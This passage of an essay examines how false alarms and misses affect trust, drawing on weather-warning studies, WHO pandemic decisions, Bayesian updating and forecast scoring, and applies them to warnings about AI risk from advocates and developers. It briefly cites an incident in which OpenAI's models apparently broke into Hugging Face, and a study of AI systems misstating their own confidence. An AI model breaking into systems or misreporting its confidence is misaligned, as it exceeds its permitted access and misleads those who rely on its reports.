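Suppose a developer delays a new AI system because a test suggests it could help someone make a biological weapon, and then announces that the test was faulty. This closely resembles the open false alarm at the nuclear plant, because the developer controlled the hazard, accepted a setback to itself and explained the mistake. The model predicts that the developer would lose little trust and might gain some, at least the first time.

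The prediction doesn't extend to every alarm from a developer. An executive who warns that AI could cause human extinction while the company keeps selling its models has not shut anything down. Listeners who suspect the warning is advertising will think the company gains from it, which lowers trust. The nuclear experiment is no reason to expect such a warning to raise trust if it proved false.

If a developer calls a model safe, later learns of a dangerous fault that its tests missed, and hides the fault until a journalist finds out, it can be expected to lose a lot of trust, because it has failed on all three qualities. It may lose even more than the plant managers did, since the managers in the experiment's closed events were only less than fully open, and publicly denying a known fault is worse than keeping quiet. Admitting the fault early should reduce the loss, though the results for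 the open miss suggest that some loss would remain.

Predicting the effect of an advocate's overclaim takes more guesswork, because these experiments tested people in charge of a hazard, not outside critics. *Trust me, I'm a Scientist (Not a Developer)* (Eiser, Stafford and colleagues, 2009) offers some evidence about outsiders, from a survey about contaminated land in two English urban regions. Residents trusted independent scientists most and property developers least. They also trusted residents' groups, despite considering them relatively inexpert, because the groups seemed open and seemed to have residents' interests at heart. These two qualities predicted trust in a source better than perceived expertise did.

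By extrapolation, an honest false alarm could do fairly little harm to trust in an advocate. Being wrong would count against their expertise, which was not the main reason people trusted them. An overclaim is riskier because it misdescribes the evidence, so, once exposed, it also counts against the advocate's openness. The advocate would still get some credit for caution. On the additive figures, this combination (a closed false alarm) produces a small loss of about 0.2 points.

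That figure is probably too low. The false alarm that closed the plant misled nobody, whereas an overclaim misleads everyone who believes it. The plant also bore the burden of its own caution, while an advocate's warning mostly burdens other people, such as companies that delay products and users who give up something useful. And since people expect advocates to warn, they learn less about how careful an advocate is from one more warning than they learn about a plant manager from a shutdown.

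An advocate who publicly corrects their own overclaim would move closer to the open false alarm, but only if they do it before a critic does, since the managers in the open items volunteered the bad news themselves.

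## What do repeated false alarms do to listeners and to those who warn?

White and Eiser's participants judged one false alarm at a time, so their finding that an open false alarm can raise trust may not hold for repeated false alarms. The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. Researchers have looked for it mainly in weather warnings, which are frequent and easy to check afterwards. Some found that false alarms made people less likely to protect themselves, others found no effect, and one team found that people who thought false alarms were common took shelter more often.

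Most of these studies use the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. About three in four US tornado warnings are false by this measure.

### Experiments

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students act as a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. 354 students took part (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015). Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting paid off whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. The students got advice from a computer aid, and the researchers varied how cautious that advice was. Eighteen of the 60 nights were freezing.

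| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights without advice to salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Students with the 10% aid followed its advice less often, trusted it less and earned less than students with the 20% aid. The effect was moderate and partly reflected good judgement, since salting at a 10% chance of freezing loses money on average. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. The aid with the fewest false alarms led to worse decisions, presumably because it didn't advise salting on most of the freezing nights. Telling students the probability of freezing improved their decisions and their willingness to follow advice more than reducing false alarms did.

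Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, compared false alarms and misses in an online experiment with 2,000 UK residents. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and then said how many of their 500 points they would pay for protection. One group had accurate forecasts. A second had false alarms in nearly half of the first nine seasons, and a third had misses about as often. In the tenth season all three groups had accurate forecasts, and the researchers compared how much each group offered to pay.

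| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many misses | 349 | 202 |

False alarms made people respond less to warnings, and misses made them less reassured when there was no warning. The effects were small and about equal, at 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations. People who had experienced many false alarms still relied on the forecast when it gave no warning. People who had experienced many misses offered more even after a warning, perhaps because they concluded that the forecasts understated every risk. This last result is less certain, because some earlier studies found that misses made people less willing to act on warnings.

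The cry-wolf effect was small considering how bad the forecasts were. Over the first nine seasons, extreme weather followed about 75% of warnings in the accurate group but only about 42% in the false-alarm group. Yet the false-alarm group later offered only 8% less after a warning. The stated probabilities may have limited the effect, since they influenced offers much more than past errors did. But the effect lasted, with false alarms in the first three seasons reducing offers in the tenth about as much as recent ones did. Early misses had less effect than recent ones.

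### Hurricanes, tornadoes and floods

In the summer of 1996, officials told residents of the Carolina coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, so many South Carolinians who left for Bertha had evacuated unnecessarily. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents and found that this false alarm had little influence on what they did about Fran. Many people preferred to judge the danger for themselves, regardless of how accurate officials had been.

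Data on tornado deaths and injuries suggest a stronger effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In areas where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. These figures concern actual harm, which cannot be studied in a laboratory. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms might also differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture.

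A similar result from Japan rests on limited data. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied 127 municipalities hit by floods in 2018. They found more deaths, injuries and property losses where the false-alarm ratio was higher, and no clear effect of missed floods. However, they had false-alarm figures only for four prefectures and gave every municipality its prefecture's figure, so the ratio took at most four values. The figures also came from the 2018 floods themselves, and the study assumed that earlier warnings had been about as accurate.

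Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with an estimated 18% or so lower odds of acting. People's beliefs about how common false alarms were did not predict whether they acted. Most people thought false alarms were rare, with 65% choosing 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false.

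Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019), however, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the share of warnings in their counties that were false alarms did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Two studies of Japanese residents disagree with each other. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, 2026) surveyed 997 people on Kyushu and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, 2025) studied 419 people who had been under a heavy-rain warning in 2023 and found that how common they thought false alarms were had no significant effect on whether they took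 protective action.

| | Where more warnings were actually false | Where people believed more warnings were false |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues, tornadoes | Less protective action | No effect on action |
| Lim and colleagues, tornadoes | No effect on action | More protective action |
| Watanabe and colleagues, floods | No effect on beliefs about false alarms | Less evacuation |
| Matsuda and colleagues, heavy rain | Not tested | No effect on action |

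### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from treating the actual and perceived ratios as the same. In the three surveys in the table that compared them, people's beliefs about false alarms had little or no connection with the record. But Kotani and colleagues describe a US survey by Ripberger and others (2015) in which people did think false alarms were more common where more tornado warnings had been false. The US National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning was false or why, so people have to work it out for themselves. People also define false alarms differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of that second group mentioned lies. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that people judge a flood warning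 by conditions near their home, although it covers a whole municipality.

Trust may affect how common people think false alarms are more than the actual record does. In the telephone interviews, people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer. So if a survey finds that distrustful people also think false alarms are common, it can't show which came first. The odd result in the south-eastern survey may have a similar explanation. People who take shelter at every warning have more reason to notice when no tornado comes, so sheltering could make false alarms seem common.

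That survey was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of the actual false alarm ratio. The ratio averaged about 87% in participants' counties, and for roughly 30% of participants, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been false. Ratios that high leave little difference between counties to study.

Another source of confusion is that what people say after a false alarm doesn't show how they would respond to the next one. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, Nautilus reports in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024), at least one person told researchers he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. Studies of real storms record behaviour, but they can't control who has experienced false alarms. Experiments can control this, but only with small stakes.

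How much a warning disrupts people's lives probably matters too. Going to a safe room for a tornado takes minutes, while evacuating for a hurricane can mean days away from home and work, so an unnecessary evacuation should cause more resentment. Disruption can't explain everything, though, since Dow and Cutter found little effect even for evacuations.

Israel's first public earthquake alert, on 26 October 2024, shows how forgiving people can be of a well-explained mistake that does little harm. The Israeli army had set off 370 tonnes of explosives just across the Lebanese border. According to Schardong (2025), in *Earthquake early-warning alert in Israel due to a 370 T explosion*, the blast was equivalent to a magnitude 3.6 earthquake. The warning system classified it as magnitude 5.2 and alerted more than a million people. Elbaz, El-Hai and Zitun report in *Explosions in Lebanon prompt false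 earthquake alerts in northern Israel* that the army's spokesman publicly explained the cause.

Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon after the alert. Most were still motivated to follow earthquake guidance and were fairly tolerant of false alerts, even after a year of almost daily missile alerts. They were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, so tolerance seems to depend on the type of warning. The survey measured attitudes after a single error, so it provides little evidence of how people would behave after ten.

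Carnation, Washington, lies below a dam and had eight false alarms in about four years, according to Nautilus. The first, in July 2020, lasted more than 40 minutes and announced that the dam had failed. Many residents fled, and traffic jammed the road out of town. The mayor says that each time the siren sounded he drove to the evacuation site, and nobody followed. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This is an anecdote from one town, but it describes what people did after repeated false alarms that had badly frightened them.

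### Near misses that look like proof of safety

When a hurricane turns away at the last moment, one person may see a false alarm and another a narrow escape, depending partly on what they already know. For example, someone who knows that a certain mistake causes an accident one time in fifty will take each harmless instance as a reminder of the danger. Someone who doesn't know the rate will reasonably take each one as evidence that the mistake rarely causes accidents, and may feel quite safe after a hundred harmless instances.

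In experiments by Robin Dillon-Merrill, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, people took considerably fewer precautions after hearing about a near miss that seemed to show how well someone had prevented an accident. If the account stressed that only luck had prevented the accident, people took about as many precautions as those who had heard of no near miss.

A warning followed by a near miss can therefore damage the source's credibility even when the danger was real. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 could have this effect. Advocates can cite it as evidence that AI agents may do serious damage, but listeners who don't know how often such break-ins end badly may conclude that an AI system broke into another company and nothing terrible followed. To prevent this, an advocate would have to explain what stopped the harm and whether that would stop it again.

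### How criticism changes the people who warn

False alarms may also make people more reluctant to give warnings. US tornado forecasters provide the clearest example. Lim and colleagues report that the false-alarm ratio fell after 2012 because of a greater emphasis on avoiding false alarms, but forecasters also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters' skill had not changed, but they had raised their threshold for warning.

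Fewer false alarms might make people take each warning more seriously, but it is uncertain whether this would save lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to improve detection, or the reverse.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a more famous example, but the evidence is weaker. In June 2009, WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1, a new influenza virus. The virus spread around the world, but most people who caught it had a mild illness, and several governments had bought far more vaccine than they needed. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and of secrecy about its advisers' links to drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing. WHO was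 right about the spread, so the fair complaint is that it communicated badly how severe the illness was.

In March 2014, Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. Commentators have suggested that WHO's leaders waited because they feared being accused of another overreaction.

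The order of events fits this explanation, but there are others. Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials discussed an emergency declaration in June 2014 and worried that it might anger the affected countries, harm their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO had also cut its budget for responding to outbreaks, and earlier Ebola outbreaks had stayed small. Officials may still have feared embarrassment without writing it down.

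WHO's response to polio is a better test. On 5 May 2014, about six weeks after the report from Guinea, it declared an international emergency over the spread of polio. If the criticism of 2009 had made its leaders reluctant to declare any emergency, they would probably not have declared this one. The test isn't decisive, because WHO had campaigned against polio for decades and few people would have accused it of inventing the danger. The criticism of 2009 may therefore have caused the delay over Ebola, but nobody has shown that WHO would have acted sooner without it.

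### What carries over to AI

In the experiments, participants received many forecasts from one source and soon learned whether each was right. People hear far fewer specific warnings about advanced AI, and many of these have no clear outcome, so listeners can't learn an advocate's false-alarm ratio this way. Their beliefs about the advocate's record will probably matter more than the record itself. The tornado and flood surveys suggest that such beliefs can be badly wrong and may depend on whether people already trusted the source. An accusation of crying wolf could therefore reduce an advocate's credibility even if the advocate had raised few false alarms.

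If the results of Hembach-Stunden and colleagues apply to AI, each error mainly discredits later messages of the same kind. An advocate's false alarms would weaken the advocate's next warning, and a developer's false reassurances would weaken its next reassurance, though people might still believe the developer if it announced a danger. For someone trying to warn the public, false alarms would then be the more damaging error, even though White and Eiser found that misses reduce trust more.

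The effect of false alarms is harder to predict for AI because listeners have rival sources. A town usually has one weather service, and people who distrust it still have to decide what to do when the siren sounds. AI has many advocates and developers, who often contradict each other. After one advocate's false alarm, listeners could turn to a more careful advocate or lose trust in everyone who warns about AI. None of these studies tested which is more likely.

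Many AI warnings also give the public nothing in particular to do. People who read that AI may become dangerous and carry on as before lose little if the warning proves false, so they have less reason to resent it than someone who evacuated because of a false alarm. Officials and companies could lose more, because responding might mean passing a law or delaying a product. Any cry-wolf effect might therefore appear first among officials and companies, whose response matters most, while opinion polls show little change.

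The students in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment made better decisions when they knew the probability of freezing, which suggests that advocates and developers should say how likely they think a danger is. But the students saw such forecasts night after night and could learn how reliable they were. Nobody can learn that from a single forecast of a 10% chance of human extinction. Forecasts of narrower events, such as a serious AI-enabled attack on a power grid within a year, would be easier to test and would give listeners a record to judge. How many false alarms listeners should accept from a forecaster depends on how much harm a correct warning could prevent.

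## How many false alarms should a reasonable listener forgive?

A warning is worth acting on when the probability of the danger (p) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L) is greater than the cost of responding (C). A source should therefore warn whenever p > C/L. This assumes that responding prevents the whole loss.

Nesse (2018) uses the formula in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why healthy people have panic attacks. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 1% chance that a lion made the noise. At exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 flights are unnecessary. Likewise, villagers whose flock is worth a hundred times the trouble of running up the hill should accept up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf.

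Ninety-nine false alarms for each real one is an upper limit, because only the weakest justified warnings are about risks right at the 1% threshold. A source that warns of every risk above 1% will usually be right more than one time in a hundred. Nesse adds that better information can make false alarms rarer without making anyone less safe, which is the advantage the skilled rain forecaster had over the nervous one.

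### Whose costs count?

People can agree on the probability of a danger and still disagree about whether a warning was justified. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assign dollar values to the events in Aesop's fable. Each time the boy calls, six villagers lose an hour's work worth $10 each, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. Answering an alarm therefore costs $60 and could prevent a $600 loss, so the boy should call whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, and up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false. The villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three false alarms.

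Now suppose the shepherd thinks losing sheep to a wolf would be 100 times as bad as having to respond to an alarm, while the villagers think it would be 10 times as bad. At a 5% chance of a wolf, the shepherd expects a loss five times as bad as responding, so he shouts. The villagers expect a loss half as bad as responding, so they stay at home. Both are acting reasonably. But if the shepherd only shouts "wolf", the villagers can't tell a 5% alarm from a 50% one, and they may ignore both. If he shouts the probability, they can ignore the 5% alarms and still respond to the 50% ones.

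Disputes about AI have the same structure. An advocate thinking about human extinction will consider the loss vastly greater than the cost of acting. A company deciding whether to delay a product would pay much of the cost but suffer only a small share of the loss, so it will want a much higher probability of harm before it acts.

Roulston and Smith calculated the best probability threshold for issuing a warning when people respond more readily to sources with higher thresholds. In one version, the loss is 100 times the cost of responding, and about 40% of people would respond to a source that warned at a 1% chance of disaster, against 79% for one that warned at 30%. The best threshold is then about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts average costs by more than half. With less patient listeners and a response that costs almost nothing, the best threshold is 58%, so the source would not warn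 about a 50% chance of disaster.

These large savings arise when high-probability forecasts are fairly common. When they are rare and listeners are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because the source is hardly ever sure enough to warn anyone. Warnings of an AI catastrophe probably fit this second case, so advocates who protect their credibility by waiting for a near-certain danger may gain little.

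### Which errors do people prefer?

False alarms add up when a danger is rare, because there are many safe occasions on which to raise one, even though the threshold formula makes each one look minor. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) tested whether people take this into account. The 207 participants, mostly students, would lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they paid $5 for protection. On average, protection was worth buying when the chance of a black ball was above 25%. Before deciding, participants could buy a hint from a randomly chosen gremlin. Some gremlins were honest, some always said "black" and some always said "white", and participants knew the mix.

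If the chance of a black ball is 10%, a perfect hint is worth $1.50 to someone who wants only to minimise average losses. The hint is still worth $1.00 if it misses a third of the black balls, but it is worth nothing if it instead raises a false alarm for a third of the white balls.

Participants did not make this distinction. Their offers fell by similar amounts for either kind of error, however common black balls were. When black balls were rare, they overpaid by about 60 cents on average for hints prone to false alarms. When asked to explain their decisions about protection, 70 people mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins, and some said they bought protection if there was a dishonest gremlin of either kind. Ugarov and colleagues suggest that people may therefore choose an oversensitive alarm and later tire of it, though the experiment was too short to test this.

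False alarms also made participants doubt reassurances that were certain to be true. If the only dishonest gremlins are those that always say "black", a gremlin that says "white" must be honest. Yet when a gremlin from such a group said "white", 28% of participants still bought protection, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found no such doubt among people who had lived through many false alarms, so people may learn which way a source errs better from experience than from a description.

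### How much trust should one error cost?

The threshold shows whether a warning was worth giving. To decide how much to trust the source next time, a listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. The listener starts with the odds that the source is careful and multiplies them by the probability of what happened if the source is careful, divided by its probability if the source is careless.

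The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often careful and careless sources are wrong about AI. The listener starts by assuming that each source is equally likely to be careful or careless.

| What happens | Chance if the source is careful | Chance if it is careless | Belief that it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advocate gives five independent warnings, each at 10%, and none comes true | 59% | 95% | Falls from 50% to 38% |
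| A developer calls a system "99% safe", and it fails | 1% | 10% | Falls from 50% to 9% |
| Someone's factual claim about an incident proves wrong | 5% | 40% | Falls from 50% to 11% |

In the top row, a careful advocate's warnings come true the stated 10% of the time, and a careless advocate's only 1% of the time. The chance of five false alarms in a row is therefore 0.9⁵, or 59%, for the careful advocate and 0.99⁵, or 95%, for the careless one. Because five false alarms are likely from either advocate, the listener learns little from them. It would take about 24 to damage an advocate's credibility as much as the one failure damages the developer's.

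This difference comes from how confident the source was, not from who is speaking. Belief in an advocate who wrongly declares a disaster 99% certain also falls to 9% if careless advocates are wrong about such claims 10% of the time. A careful source's 10% warnings fail 90% of the time, so one failure can cut the odds that the source is careful by at most a tenth. Its 99% assurances fail only 1% of the time, so one failure can cut those odds by up to 99%, depending on how often a less careful source's assurances fail. If overconfident developers' systems failed only 2% of the time, belief in this developer would fall to 33%.

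With the same numbers, the odds that the advocate is careful rise tenfold if one of the advocate's 10% warnings comes true, which makes up for about 24 false alarms. A developer regains credibility more slowly, because each safe release raises the odds that it is careful by only a tenth.

Someone who overclaims about an incident, or wrongly says a fault is fixed, can't reply that they only gave a probability. In the example, one refutation therefore does almost as much damage as the failed assurance, and a second would reduce belief to under 2%.

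It should also matter who finds the mistake. Suppose careful sources correct 80% of their own factual errors before anyone else exposes them, and careless sources correct 20%. A listener who is 50% confident that a source is careful should drop to 33% after seeing it correct its own error, but to 3% if a critic exposes the error first. On these assumptions, a reasonable listener would treat open errors far more leniently than closed ones, as White and Eiser's participants did.

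### Less trust can still be enough to act on

A listener may reasonably think less of a source and still act on its next warning. In the advocate's case, the first 10% warning has a 5.5% chance of being right, halfway between the careful advocate's 10% and the careless one's 1%. That chance falls to about 4.5% after five false alarms and about 1.8% after 24. Whether it is still high enough to justify acting depends on the stakes.

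| Loss as a multiple of the cost of acting | Act on the first warning? | Act after 5 false alarms? | Act after 24 false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | No | No | No |

Even listeners with the same opinion of a source can differ in how many false alarms they should forgive, from none to dozens. A town official who stops responding to warnings may have lost faith in the forecaster, or may have more to lose from responding than other listeners do.

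### Warnings about the same danger

The example treats the five warnings as independent, but many warnings about AI concern the same danger. If an advocate gives the same 10% forecast five times, and all five must come true or fail together, they count as one forecast. If they fail, belief that the advocate is careful falls only to 48%.

A danger can also grow. Scott Alexander's essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a doctor who tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never claimed that any of the smaller doses would kill, and surviving one dose is little evidence that twice as much is safe.

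Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of the largest AI models, complained that people had worried about earlier, smaller models that turned out to be harmless. Alexander replies that checking too early a few times doesn't make it pointless to check again, because AI must become powerful at some point. He says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists.

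Alexander argues that this does not excuse someone who warns forever. He imagines a pundit, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Nothing steadily raises the chance of that outcome to certainty from one election to the next, so her failed predictions should count against her, heavily if she puts the chance at 98% and only a little if she puts it at 2%.

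Alexander's distinction is sound, but it protects fewer AI warnings than it may seem to. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models already supports the claim that AI will become able to do serious damage. Human extinction is different, because AI could become extremely capable without ever killing everyone. An advocate who forecasts extinction therefore needs an argument beyond the drug example to show that the risk is rising.

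Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, supports the objection with a history of failed predictions. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Mueller compares these predictions to current talk of a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade.

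Grew and Morgenthau were nearly certain, so their failed predictions should damage their credibility much more than a decade without a catastrophe should damage that of someone who gave a 10% chance. Their mistakes are also not direct evidence of how carefully an AI researcher works. But Mueller's list is a good reason to start with less trust in anyone who predicts the end of civilisation. If the listener in the example had started with a 10% chance that the advocate was careful, the chance that the first warning was right would be 1.9%. That would still justify a response if the loss were 100 times the cost of responding, but not if it were 50 times.

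Bayes' rule limits how long someone can keep warning and stay credible, provided they give a probability. Someone who puts the danger at 10% a year will have lost most of their credibility after 24 quiet years. At 1% a year, the limit is very weak. Belief in the person's warnings would fall only from 50% to 27% after a quiet century, even when they are compared with a source whose warnings never come true.

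### Vague warnings and strong evidence

A listener can't apply this reasoning to a warning without a date or a probability, so such a warning shouldn't earn much belief. Real listeners seem to be more generous. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which participants judged possible collaborators and advisers, some confident and some cautious, and then learned how well they had performed. People who had put unjustified confidence into words ended up with a worse reputation than cautious people. Those who had shown it only through their manner kept a better reputation than cautious people, unless their manner clearly referred to a claim that others could check. An advocate who sounds grave without predicting anything may keep their credibility in the same way, and so may an executive who sounds relaxed about safety.

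The Bayesian example also leaves out why the source believed what it said. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, give the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger after a car accident because the passenger has an identical twin. In their experiments, confident speakers who were wrong regained trust if their evidence had been strong, while those who were right lost trust if they had only guessed. A reasonable listener should do the same, since good evidence is a sign of a careful source even when the conclusion is wrong. Advocates and developers therefore have reason to publish their evidence before anyone knows who is right. For the same reason, a later disaster wouldn't fully excuse an earlier warning that went beyond the evidence.

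### Exaggerating for a sceptical audience

The example assumes that sources say what they believe. Suppose an advocate thinks a danger has a 10% chance but expects listeners to halve any figure they hear. The advocate might say 20% so that listeners end up believing 10%. Once listeners notice, they will discount further, and they will take an honest advocate who says 10% the least seriously.

Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. *The Confidence Game* summarises Crawford and Sobel's classic 1982 result that messages carry less information as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, until they carry none.

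*The Confidence Game* (2026) uses this theory as background for a study of AI systems that misstate their own confidence, but the theory applies equally to people.

Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, show that listeners can discount an expert's warnings even when the expert means well. They model an expert who knows how harmful a shared danger such as climate change is and wants the best for everyone. Each listener gains from contributing to the danger and cares only about their own share of the damage. The expert counts the damage to everybody, and so would often like each listener to be more worried than the facts alone would make them. Listeners realise this and discount what the expert says.

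Under fairly mild assumptions, listeners learn nothing from an expert if the total harm to all of them in the mildest possible case is at least as great as the harm one listener already expects to suffer. The expert would then want to sound the alarm whatever the truth. For example, if each listener expects 5 units of harm and the mildest case would do 1 unit to each, communication fails with five or more listeners. Colo and Pommey believe that real climate experts are honest, but in the model listeners ignore honest experts too.

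Companies competing to build AI are in a similar position to these listeners, since each keeps the profit from its own system but bears only part of any wider harm. They may therefore dismiss an advocate's sincere warning because the advocate would have reason to give it even if it were false. The public can apply the same reasoning to a developer that would call its product safe whatever its tests found. Evidence that outsiders can check can avoid this problem, because the model covers only claims that listeners can't verify. Repeated dealings can also help, since a source may stay honest so that it will be believed later.

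### Keeping score

One proposed remedy is to keep detailed records of what people and movements predict and score them, instead of denouncing individual false alarms. The choice of score matters when dangers are rare. A common one, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. With rare dangers, it can barely separate a careful forecaster from one who dismisses every danger. If one of ten possible disasters happens, someone who gave each a 10% chance scores 0.09, and someone who called all ten impossible scores 0.10.

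A logarithmic score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a source gave to what actually happened, which is equivalent to multiplying those probabilities, as in Bayes' rule. If a forecaster calls a disaster impossible and it happens, their score becomes infinitely bad and no later forecast can repair it. This suits cases where false reassurance is very dangerous, but it could also ruin a good forecaster's score over one careless "never".

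Some evidence suggests that people judge sources more fairly when they see probabilities. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. When protection was expensive, students who saw the probability of a loss bought it in 88% of the rounds where it was the best choice, compared with 62% for students who saw only a recommendation. False alarms reduced compliance in both groups, but more among students who saw only recommendations. Explaining how the recommendations were worked out was a poor substitute for showing the probabilities.

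Listeners may still be less reasonable than the one in the example. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers hear the boy's estimate, find no wolf and call him an alarmist.

The parable is fiction, but headlines that leave out a forecast's conditions can provoke the same reaction. People can also be too lenient. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that participants discounted overconfident advisers, but much less than they should have. A developer whose "99% safe" system failed might therefore keep more trust than the 9% in the example.

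If a source has a good record on narrow forecasts, that would be some reason to take its forecast about extinction seriously, even though nobody can score that one. Developers would also have to state, before releasing a system, how likely they think it is to fail. A listener can reasonably hold it against an advocate or a developer if they refuse to give any figure that others could check.

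## Are advocates and companies judged by different standards?

A listener who followed Bayes' rule would treat an advocate and a developer alike if they made equally confident claims on equally good evidence. Peter Sandman, an American consultant who has advised companies, government agencies and activist groups on how to talk about risk, thinks the public treats the two differently. In 2006 he argued that people tolerate half-truths that alarm them but punish half-truths that reassure them.

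Sandman thinks both sides of a risk dispute rarely lie but often tell half-truths, meaning slanted or selective statements that contain no outright lie. One of his clients, a mining company in Asia, complained that its activist critics were liars. He and the client searched the activists' website for an hour and found many one-sided claims but no lies. They then found similar claims on the company's own site. Sandman thinks most people assume that activists exaggerate dangers and companies exaggerate safety, but don't much mind when activists do it and mind a lot when companies do.

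### Why people might forgive an alarm

Sandman argues partly by analogy with smoke alarms, which manufacturers make oversensitive because missing a fire is far worse than sounding a false alarm. Sandman thinks people want activists and journalists to warn of possible dangers, and want companies to be very sure before they reassure the public.

This is the threshold argument for accepting false alarms. It explains why people would forgive an honest false alarm, but not why they would forgive an exaggeration, which Sandman also needs to explain. A sensitive smoke alarm goes off early, but it doesn't misreport how much smoke there is. Similarly, someone who wants early warnings should be glad to hear from an advocate who sees a 5% chance of disaster and says so, but has no reason to be glad if that advocate says 50%.

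People hold a large company to a stricter standard than its critics, perhaps partly because its power lets it do a lot of damage with a misleading statement. Companies resent this. Sandman says he has never had a client that thought it was stronger than its opponents, though the public usually sees the company as the stronger side.

Motives probably matter more. According to Sandman, people watching a dispute ask who has their interests at heart, who knows what they are doing, and who is like them. Activists normally seem more altruistic and companies more competent, while either could seem more like the audience. An activist's wrong number therefore looks like a well-meant mistake, but if a company makes the same mistake, its critics can present it as greed and many people will believe them. Sandman advises companies to dispute their critics' facts but not their motives. This fits the survey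 of residents near contaminated land, who trusted local groups for their openness and concern despite doubting their expertise.

### What the licence does not cover

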